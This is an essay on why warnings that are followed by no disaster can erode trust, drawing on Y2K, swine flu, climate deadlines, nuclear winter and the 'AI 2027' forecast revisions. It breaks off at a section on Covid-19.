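Tornado forecasters can regain trust when a warning comes true. In the Bayesian example, if the fourth warning came true, trust in the warner who had implied a 50% chance would rise from 25% to 77%, because a reliable warner is ten times as likely as an alarmist to be right. Someone who warns of human extinction can never regain trust this way, because everyone alive to judge such warnings has seen only ones that didn't come true, however large or small the risk was.

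It is also unclear what counts as a false alarm about AI. A commenter on the parable distinguishes a boy who says that a wolf could come any evening from one who says that a wolf is in the village now. A tornado warning is of the second kind, so it is a false alarm if no tornado comes. Most warnings about extinction from AI are of the first kind. A scientist who says in three successive years that AI could one day kill everyone has repeated one claim, and three years without a catastrophe do not make it a false alarm. Listeners may still count three false alarms, particularly if the scientist sounded as though the danger was close.

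After a tornado warning, people soon learn that they are safe and may be grateful to the forecaster. An ongoing danger has no all-clear, so people who worried about AI in 2023 have not had that relief.

Listeners have no record of past catastrophes to consult, so they have to judge the warner in other ways. Price advises them to look for relevant expertise and not to distrust experts because their message is unwelcome. Listeners can also see whether a warner's predictions about smaller matters come true, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. These predictions are only indirect evidence, since a person can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

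Roulston and Smith's reason for warning less often also applies only partly to AI. Forecasters who stay quiet when they are unsure keep people's trust for the storms they are sure about. This makes sense for AI if clearer evidence of danger will arrive while there is still time to act, because early warnings could then weaken the response to a later, better-supported one. If the evidence will come too late or not at all, staying quiet saves trust for a warning that nobody will be able to use.

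## Warnings followed by no disaster: Y2K and two influenza outbreaks

A warning that prevents the harm it describes can seem unnecessary afterwards, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. If programmers hear that a computer system is going to fail and repair it in time, the system keeps working, and whoever paid for the repair may wonder whether it was needed.

Nothing may happen after a warning for any of three reasons.

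| Why nothing happened | What happened to people who ignored the warning | Was the warning justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation prevented the harm | They suffered it | Yes |
| The danger was real but didn't arrive | Nothing, this time | Yes, if the danger was likely enough to be worth the precaution |
| The danger was overstated | Nothing | No |

People who prepared see the same outcome in every row. The experience of those who ignored the warning is more informative, because they suffer only if preparation is what protected the others. But it can't show whether the danger was real. A family that goes without flood insurance and stays dry may have been lucky, or may never have been at much risk.

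### The two-digit year

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, and many programs read their data from punched cards that each held about 80 characters. Programmers saved space by writing years as two digits. A program could then calculate the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from the current two-digit year. The result would be 39 in 1999 but minus 60 in 2000, because the year would be stored as 00.

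*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes early signs of trouble. In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks and Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her record listed her birth year as "88".

Most repairs were simple, but there were many of them. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, recalled in Columbia Engineering's oral history of Y2K that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs. Lengthening the year in one of them meant changing every program that exchanged data with it. Some programmers used a cheaper method, keeping the two digits but having the program read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019.

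De Jager had noticed the problem in the late 1970s, as a young computer operator at IBM. His manager laughed, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. In 1993 his article "Doomsday 2000", in the magazine Computerworld, made him famous as a prophet of doom. He later told IT World Canada that the headline wasn't his and that he had only wanted people to fix the problem.

By 1998 more powerful people were giving the warnings. News footage collected by Retro Report shows Senator Christopher Dodd advising Americans not to be in an airplane, an elevator or a hospital when the date changed, and the economist Ed Yardeni putting the risk of a global recession at 40%. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs. A fringe expected civilisation to end. De Jager had become more optimistic by then because he had seen the repairs. He spent New Year's Eve 1999 on a flight to London to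 show that he thought flying was safe.

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives US estimates ranging from about $100 billion to $225 billion. Thomas put the worldwide cost at between $300 billion and $500 billion but said the evidence was poor. Many organisations had estimated their costs by counting lines of code, often at a dollar a line. Better tools eventually cut the cost of repairing a line to a few cents, so some of these estimates may be much too high.

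### Growing awareness, falling concern

Americans became calmer as the date approached. The table shows the percentages in a series of polls by Gallup (1999).

| | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 |
| Expected major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 |
| Thought banking systems likely to fail | 63 | 55 | 48 | 38 |

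As people heard more about the danger, they also heard that the repairs were going well, and they seem to have believed it. Their falling concern may reflect this reassurance rather than warning fatigue. Gallup found that the share who were confident that the federal government would fix its computers in time rose from 68% in December 1998 to 81% in August 1999. Donald MacGregor's 2003 study, *Public response to Y2K*, discusses this "risk adaptation" alongside social amplification, the process by which news coverage and official reactions make a danger seem larger.

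The warnings caused no panic. About a quarter of Americans told CBS News that they had stocked up on food or water, and 61% said they had done nothing to prepare.

### What went wrong in January 2000

Most of the faults that people noticed were minor or funny. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process data from some spy satellites for two and a half hours.

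At least one fault was serious. A program used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, which affected their screening for Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

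Many Y2K faults probably went unrecorded because companies had no reason to publicise them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of them.

### The case against the repairs

The economist John Quiggin had argued before the date change that the danger was exaggerated. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K had been wasted. His main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little to prepare suffered no serious disruption. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. In the United States, surveys had suggested that many small businesses weren't ready.

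Quiggin also thought that people could have known this in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software had already had to handle dates in 2000. Consultants at the Gartner Group had predicted that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. There were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

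He didn't deny that the fault existed, but he recommended repairing only the few systems that had to keep running and fixing the rest when they failed, as people do with most software faults. He thought managers rejected this option because they could be sued for doing too little if anything broke, but could credit their spending if nothing did, even if they had spent too much.

### The engineers' reply

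Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, replied that engineers had found and corrected thousands of faults before they could do harm. Some tests showed what would have happened otherwise. When Chrysler set the clocks in one of its factories forward to 31 December 1999, the security system let nobody in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant ran the same test, and its computers shut down the reactor because they did not recognise the date.

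Defenders of the repairs have two explanations for Italy's escape. One is that suppliers had already corrected software sold worldwide, and late starters could use cheaper tools. Quiggin answers that if waiting worked so well, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair point about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay to develop the tools.

The other explanation is that Italy did more than it seemed to. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up with United Nations support, compared countries' spending per telephone line, using lines as a rough guide to how many computer systems each country had. The United States spent about $195 per line and Italy $97, a much smaller gap than critics implied. But the comparison seems to cover only 1999, when the Americans had already been at work for years. The firm that supplied the figures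 put total American spending at $134 billion, or roughly $780 per line. Unless Italians had spent heavily before their committee first met, the true gap was much wider than two to one.

Each side is more convincing about some systems than about others. Tests showed that the fault was widespread in financial and office software. The fears about power stations and elevators came from chips inside machines, where the danger was much smaller than predicted. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, and its figures imply that only about three had a date problem. The Senate committee reported that the expected failure rate for such chips fell from 2–3% in early 1999 to 0.001% by the end of the year. Chips that did fail often just displayed the wrong date.

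For office software, then, the dispute is about cost. Being unable to send invoices for two days is a nuisance, and repairing the program afterwards may be cheaper than checking every program beforehand. But if thousands of firms had needed the same scarce programmers in the same week, repairs could have taken two months instead of two days. The Senate committee's list includes a report of malfunctions at more than 15% of French small businesses, yet the French economy carried on. This is some evidence for Quiggin's view of small firms, but it is little guide to what would have happened if the large banks had also waited.

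A proper evaluation could have settled much of this. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on repairs and published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. Thomas and Quiggin both had reputations at stake, and no impartial body checked which of them was right. Thomas conceded that some people had exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and partly to get anyone to act.

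### How Y2K came to look like a hoax

On 6 January 2000, Rankin was already arguing against the claim that computer consultants had invented the whole problem (*Rankin On Thursday*, 2000). Most Americans didn't believe that claim at the time. In a Gallup poll on 28 December 1999, 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an overreaction (*Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*, 2000). In the CBS News poll on 2 January, 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs for the lack of trouble, while 32% thought the problems had never been serious.

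Opinion was very different by January 2024, when only 14% of Americans aged 30 and over told YouGov that Y2K was a serious problem that was effectively managed, and 68% called it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because YouGov's wording combined exaggeration with waste and some of its respondents had been five years old in 1999. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 63% to 14%. People seem to have given the repairs credit at first, then forgotten about them while still remembering the warnings.

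The polls described here don't show whether Y2K made people trust later warnings less, because none of them asked the same people, before and after the date change, how much they trusted experts on other dangers. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, observed that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K warnings beforehand and cited them as a false alarm only after the date had passed. Thomas also complained that people used Y2K to dismiss climate scientists. But these people already doubted climate change, so Y2K may have given them a new argument without making them more doubtful.

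The limited evidence points the other way. Even in 2024, Americans were more likely to approve than disapprove of how companies and the government had handled Y2K. People can think officials worried too much without holding it against them.

### The pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Government scientists thought another pandemic was possible, but the uncertainty disappeared as the warning moved up through the government. David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

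More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine that autumn, but the pandemic never came. The vaccinations did not prevent it, because the outbreak at Fort Dix had died out months before they began. Meanwhile, the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, in roughly one in 100,000 recipients. The government stopped the programme in December.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the swine flu programme for the next health secretary and published their findings in 1978 as *The Swine Flu Affair*. They accepted that officials had to take the threat seriously, but criticised them for deciding too much too soon. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone. Nobody had made the experts say how likely they thought an epidemic was, and their estimates ranged from about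 2% to 20%. By the cost-loss rule, even 2% could justify manufacturing a vaccine against a repeat of 1918. Whether to inject healthy people was a separate decision, and the case for it weakened with each month that the virus did not appear.

The episode is a poor test of whether false alarms destroy trust, because the vaccine itself paralyzed some people. Anyone who refused a vaccine in 1977 might have done so because of those injuries rather than because no pandemic came.

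### The milder pandemic of 2009

A new H1N1 virus spread from North America in the spring of 2009, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June. The pandemic was milder than officials had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, although Dawood and colleagues later estimated that about 284,000 people had died, most of them under 65.

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the 2009 swine flu outbreak a false pandemic and accused drug companies of influencing the WHO. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ reported that some of the scientists who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had also taken money from manufacturers. Shortly before declaring a pandemic, the WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. Critics took this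 as proof that the WHO had loosened its criteria for declaring one.

A committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reviewed the WHO's response and reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the organisation's decisions. But it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which had fed suspicion of such influence, and for lacking a good measure of severity. The WHO's stages of alert described how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Many people associated the word "pandemic" with 1918, so they took it as a stronger warning than the WHO's definition supported.

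The French government had ordered 94 million doses, but fewer than one person in ten took the vaccine. Peretti-Watel and colleagues found that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to nearly 40% in 2010. Among people at high risk from seasonal influenza, vaccination fell from about 60% in the winter of the pandemic to about 52% the following winter.

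The exaggerated danger may not have caused this apparent backfire. Many people in France had worried that manufacturers had rushed the vaccine, and the government had annoyed family doctors by sending patients to special vaccination centres instead of to them. These problems could have damaged trust even if the pandemic had been as deadly as officials feared.

### Why prevention earns little credit

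Politicians who prevent disasters may get no reward for it. "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A family can easily credit the government for a cheque after a flood, but may never learn that a new drain kept its street dry.

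The CBS News poll suggests that voters can appreciate prevention if they see it happening, as they did with the Y2K repairs, but the poll came only a day after the date change.

A narrow escape can also make people feel safer. In a 2011 paper on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin asked people to imagine living in an area at risk, and told some of them that similar houses had escaped damage in earlier storms by luck. These people were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who heard nothing about past storms. In a second experiment, people with a history of lucky escapes were also less inclined to evacuate, even when the researchers stated the probability of damage, because they mistook good luck for evidence of safety. The same researchers later found that the effect could reverse when the story made clear how close the disaster had come, for instance by mentioning that a tree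 had crushed a neighbour's car.

Something similar may have happened with warnings of terrorism at the turn of the millennium. In December 1999 American customs officers caught a man bringing explosives across the border to attack Los Angeles airport. In a mid-December CBS News poll, 69% of Americans expected terrorism to increase in the new century. The share fell to 45% after New Year passed quietly, 20 months before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

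### Records that could show a warning was right

People who issue warnings can make it easier to check later whether they prevented a disaster. The most useful prediction to record in advance is what will happen to those who do nothing. If a Y2K campaigner had predicted in 1998 that one in five unprepared small firms would be unable to pay their staff for a week, anyone could have tested the claim in January 2000 by surveying such firms.

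A company could also have kept an unrepaired copy of its payroll program and run it on a separate computer after the date change. Correct results would have shown that the repair was unnecessary, while an error such as a century of back pay would have given managers evidence to show anyone who called Y2K a hoax. Chrysler ran a version of this test before the date change.

People who issue warnings should also say what evidence would make them less worried. In 1976 Russell Alexander, who sat on the vaccine advisory committee, wanted to know what evidence should decide between storing the vaccine and using it. With an agreed answer, the government could have stopped before vaccinating anyone, and few people could have called it a blunder if the government had announced that the signs it was watching for had not appeared.

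Some of this would work for AI. If a company's tests show that a new model will help users build a weapon, and its engineers correct this before release, the company can keep the original results and let outsiders repeat the test on the uncorrected model. But no such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that would affect the whole world. Quiggin could point to Italy because a country that neglected its computers would mostly have harmed itself. If governments agree to slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, they will have no unprepared country to point to, because a disaster that began in one country would have reached all the others.

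## Predictions with dates attached

The date of the Y2K problem was known in advance because the fault itself determined when computers would fail. Most people who warn of a disaster have to estimate when it will come, and many announce a year. If that year passes without the disaster, their audience may decide that the danger was never real.

### Why warners name a year

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that dates appeal to climate campaigners because everyone knows what it is like to run out of time, whereas a temperature target or a quantity of carbon dioxide conveys little urgency to most people. Concordia University in Canada and a research institute in Germany put countdown clocks on their websites, showing how long the world has before its emissions commit it to a given amount of warming.

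Dates also make a prediction testable, because a claim about 2027 can be checked by 2028, while nobody can show that "AI will one day outperform scientists" is false. "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid AI progress, was deliberately written with many predictions that could fail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used those predictions to measure how fast AI was progressing.

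A less admirable reason is publicity, since "the world has until 2030" makes a better headline than "probably some time between 2030 and 2052". *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) found that forecasts of climate catastrophe had a smaller presence online if they mentioned uncertainty.

### Deadlines for action

In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable" if emissions were still rising or even level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the three years were up.

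The seven had said when it would be too late to meet a goal, and most of the harm from missing it would come decades later. So the absence of a climate catastrophe in 2020 was no evidence against them. But someone who mistook the deadline for a predicted date of disaster could count the essay as a false alarm, and someone who understood it correctly could conclude that it was now too late to bother.

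The best-known climate deadline confused the date for crossing a temperature threshold with a date for catastrophe. In October 2018 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Headline writers took the earliest date in that range and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

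Asayama and colleagues accept that the slogan helped create urgency, and they mention the school strikes that followed. But they worry that people will become cynical when 2030 arrives and the world looks much as it did in 2029, since the effects of climate change are mostly gradual. They also point out that a government facing a deadline may try to extend it instead of meeting it. It could let the temperature pass 1.5°C and promise to bring it down later, or reflect sunlight into space, which would hold the temperature steady without reducing emissions.

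This was a commentary, so it offers arguments about how the public might react, not measurements. Wagner and Samaras were kinder to the slogan in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, calling the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". A deadline can be arbitrary and still useful, like the one for tax returns, but anyone who presents it as a scientific finding would have trouble explaining an extension.

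### A median is not a promise

Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Others name the most likely year, called the mode. The two can differ, as in this invented forecast of when AI will reach some milestone.

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
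| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 15% | 50% |
| 2029 | 10% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2028. A newspaper could accurately report that the forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, even though the forecaster sees a 65% chance that the year will end without the milestone. If that happened, the listener in the earlier Bayesian example would lower her trust from 70% to about 61% if she knew the odds, or to zero if she had taken 2027 as a promise.

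### The climate forecasts that expired

Rode and Fischbeck studied 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, the earliest from around the first Earth Day in 1970. The predicted dates for 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020, according to Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, said some of his predictions of environmental collapse had "near certainty".

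All 48 predictions had failed, but some may have been deadlines for action. Prince Charles, another of the press release's examples, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if nobody acted. Such a deadline can pass without proving the warner wrong. But he then repeated the warning with a new date, which looks worse because it invites people to think he made up the first one.

The press release also says that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away, because the average prediction looked 22 years ahead before 2000 and 21 years ahead afterwards. The averages are misleading, since some very distant dates must have pulled up the later one. Only 11 of the predictions date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have expired by the end of 2020. That means more than half of the later predictions looked less than 21 years ahead.

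A predicted date that keeps receding is not always a sign of error. Someone who estimates a constant 3.4% chance of disaster each year will always have a median date about 20 years away, however many years pass without one. This defence does not apply to anyone who gave a date and called it nearly certain.

Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists. The most confident forecasts also turned up more often in web searches, so the public may mostly hear from the people who know least. But famous people get more coverage than scientists whatever they say, so confidence may not explain the attention. Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, also note that they compiled the list from online sources. Such a search would tend to find forecasts that were already famous, including those that critics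 kept quoting to mock them.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that these failures can undermine trust in climate science, but a list of forecasts can't show whether that happened. In Britain, at least, concern about climate change was holding up well in 2020, after most of these dates had passed.

### Carl Sagan and the burning oil wells

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues argued that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". The theory was hard to test without a nuclear war. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Sagan announced it in the popular media in October, two months before their paper appeared in *Science*.

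In January 1991, something like a test of the nuclear winter theory seemed to be coming, because Iraq had occupied Kuwait and might set fire to its oil wells. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that Sagan compared the possible effects to 1816, the "year without a summer" that followed a huge volcanic eruption, though they would be far milder than a nuclear winter. John Birks, a chemist who had helped originate the theory, expected significant climate effects only if the Iraqis ignited 300 to 500 wells. According to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), Sagan wrote in the Los Angeles Times on 30 January that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate the theory.

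Sagan had not named a date, but his prediction could be tested once Iraqi troops set the oilfields alight two weeks later. More than 600 wells burned, but the hemisphere did not cool. The physicist Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on the television programme *Nightline*, later wrote for the Independent Institute that rain had removed the smoke from the air after a few days.

Other scientists had expected this. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that Britain's Meteorological Office and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted the fires would have little effect on global temperatures, though perhaps a large effect nearby. Michael MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, thought the worst plausible fires would produce pollution like that of a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

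The failure hurt the credibility of nuclear winter research. Peter Hobbs, an atmospheric scientist who studied the smoke, said the failure suggested that some of the numbers behind the theory were "probably a little overblown". Singer called the whole theory "politics disguised as science". Discover (1992) raised the question of whether people would now listen to climate modellers who warned of global warming. Richard Turco, one of Sagan's co-authors, blamed television. He told the magazine that the qualifications drop out and "you get saddled with one prediction".

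Nuclear winter depends on smoke from burning cities staying in the air for months, so the oil fires were not a fair test of it. But Sagan had said beforehand that they could demonstrate the theory, which made it hard for him to credibly call them irrelevant afterwards. It is less clear how much this mattered to the public. Singer was already an opponent and, like the climate sceptics who later cited Y2K, may only have gained a new argument for his existing view.

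### Revised projections during the pandemic

In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 adults to test how Americans react when scientists admit uncertainty or revise a projection. The experiments used the models that projected the spread and deaths of Covid-19. The third, according to Medical News Today, tested how people responded to reversals caused by new findings. Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* that hearing about the reversals was associated with lower trust in science.

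In the last two experiments, messages that presented a projection's worst outcome as very likely won more support than messages that acknowledged uncertainty. Someone who wants people to act right away therefore has a reason to sound certain. Kriner thought that sounding certain could do harm in the long run, as new data contradicted the confident claims.

That is a reasonable inference from the two results, but these experiments did not test it directly. To test it, researchers would have to give some people a confident forecast and others an uncertain one, then tell both groups that things had turned out worse than forecast.

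In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns report an experiment with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Everyone read an estimate of how safe or how effective an imaginary Covid-19 vaccine was, and some also saw the range within which the true figure probably lay. Seeing the range did not significantly reduce people's belief in the figures or their willingness to take the vaccine. When everyone then learned that the vaccine had done worse than the estimate but had stayed just inside the range, people who had seen the range reacted less badly.

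This fits poorly with the finding that uncertainty makes a message less persuasive. Earlier research reviewed by Stedtnitz and colleagues may explain this. People minded a numerical range less than a vague admission in words, and gaps in the data less than disagreement between experts. However, the protection in the experiment was only partial, and the bad news had to fall inside the range. The experiment also measured trust in the vaccine, not in the people who made the forecast.

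### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027" in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all computer programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The forecasters meant 2027 as the single most likely year, not their median estimate, but few people who saw only the title would have known that.

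AI then progressed more slowly than in the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. The group had also pushed back its forecasts. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

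*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved that median back to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a slight change in August. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

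Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Under the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%. But METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the forecasters' methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Better evidence could easily move the forecast later again.

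Forecasters who follow the evidence will sometimes change their minds in both directions, and the group had said that it would. People who see only the headlines may read that disaster is due in 2027, then that it isn't, then that it is. If the experiment on reversals applies here, some of them will trust the forecasters less, even though refusing to revise the forecast would have been worse.

### Right about capability, untested on harm

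The date in "AI 2027" looked absurdly early to many people in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had been too cautious. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, made the worst forecasts. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

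Mathematics produced the largest misses. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

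These misses share a cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and many forecasters, including Todd, assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. The faster pace continued, so this one assumption made them underestimate progress on many tests. Forecasters who now correct for this error could overshoot if progress slows.

Most of these forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted no large change in GDP or employment by now. AI's abilities exceeded the forecasts, but its economic effects did not. Someone who had foreseen AI's progress in mathematics would still have been wrong to conclude that mass unemployment would follow by 2026.

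Fischbeck draws a similar distinction for climate predictions. A scientist may correctly predict how far the sea will rise, but that rise may not cause a catastrophic flood if people build defences. In Kuwait, the wells burned as Sagan had feared, but the cooling he had warned of didn't follow.

Dated forecasts of harm from AI are rarer than dated forecasts of what it will be able to do. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one from November 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until safety and security were much better. Because he said only that a takeover was possible, the lack of one by November 2027 would be only weak evidence against him, though many people would probably count it as a failed prediction.

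The AI Futures Project's November forecast will be easier to score, but only if nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose, as it assumes. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the forecast may have missed because the warning worked.

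## How warnings become partisan

Few people can check a forecast about AI or the climate for themselves, so many judge it partly by who else believes it, especially whether their own party does. A scientist who has made no mistake can still lose the trust of half an audience if politicians whom that half dislikes take up the warning.

### Sorting, polarization and backlash

People who say a warning has "polarized" the public may mean any of three things. The table shows them in an invented country with two parties of equal size, where nothing except the warning changes anyone's mind. Each cell gives the percentages of people who are very worried, somewhat worried and not worried about a danger.

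| | Party A | Party B | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 |
| Partisan sorting | 50 / 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 30 / 40 / 30 |
| Polarization | 45 / 10 / 45 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 45 / 10 / 45 |
| Backlash in party B | 30 / 40 / 30 | 10 / 40 / 50 | 20 / 40 / 40 |

Partisan sorting occurs when a person's party comes to predict their view. In polarization, people move from the middle to the extremes, but their party still doesn't predict which extreme they choose. In a backlash, the warning backfires with some people, here the supporters of party B.

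Backlash in one party widens the gap between the two, so it is one cause of sorting. But sorting can also happen without backlash, if a warning makes party A more worried and party B doesn't react. The gap can even widen without anyone changing their mind about the danger, if worried people leave party B for party A.

### Three premises

Political scientists call a signal from a party's politicians or media an elite cue, because it tells the party's supporters what people like them think. The usual explanation of how warnings divide the public relies on such cues and has three premises:

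1. Most people hear about a warning through politicians and political news, not from the scientists who gave it.
2. They tend to accept what their own party's politicians say about it.
3. They tend to reject what the other party's politicians say about it.

If all three premises are true, a warning that only one party repeats will win over that party's supporters and repel the other's. If only the third is false, the warning will still win over the first group but won't affect the second.

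*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes cues as shortcuts that spare people the work of judging science most of them don't understand. Using these shortcuts isn't foolish, but a party's position can be a poor guide to the evidence.

### Climate change

Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. A familiar explanation is that companies and conservative think tanks deliberately spread doubt about the science. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on Democratic politicians, arguing that Republicans became more sceptical in reaction to hearing them warn about climate change.

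One study combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly measure going back to 1986. It then used software to analyse news coverage for messages and other factors that might have influenced scepticism. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with messages from party politicians, especially Democrats.

Timing alone is weak evidence of cause. Democrats probably talk about the climate most when a climate bill is before Congress, which is also when the bill's opponents campaign hardest. Either could be making Republicans more sceptical. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. The experiment is better evidence that cues can change opinions, but it can't show how much of the trend since the 1990s they caused.

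The two explanations are compatible. A Republican who disliked hearing about the climate from a Democratic senator still needed reasons to disbelieve the warning, and the think tanks supplied them. Organised doubt may also have discouraged Republican politicians from repeating the warning, which left Democrats to deliver it.

Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution, though scientists agree on both. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but had no bearing on their views of evolution. So a general distrust of science is not enough to explain their doubts about climate change, which they seem to have picked up partly from political coverage. The finding doesn't settle which messages mattered,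 since the news carried both Democratic warnings and sceptical replies.

### Covid-19 in seven countries

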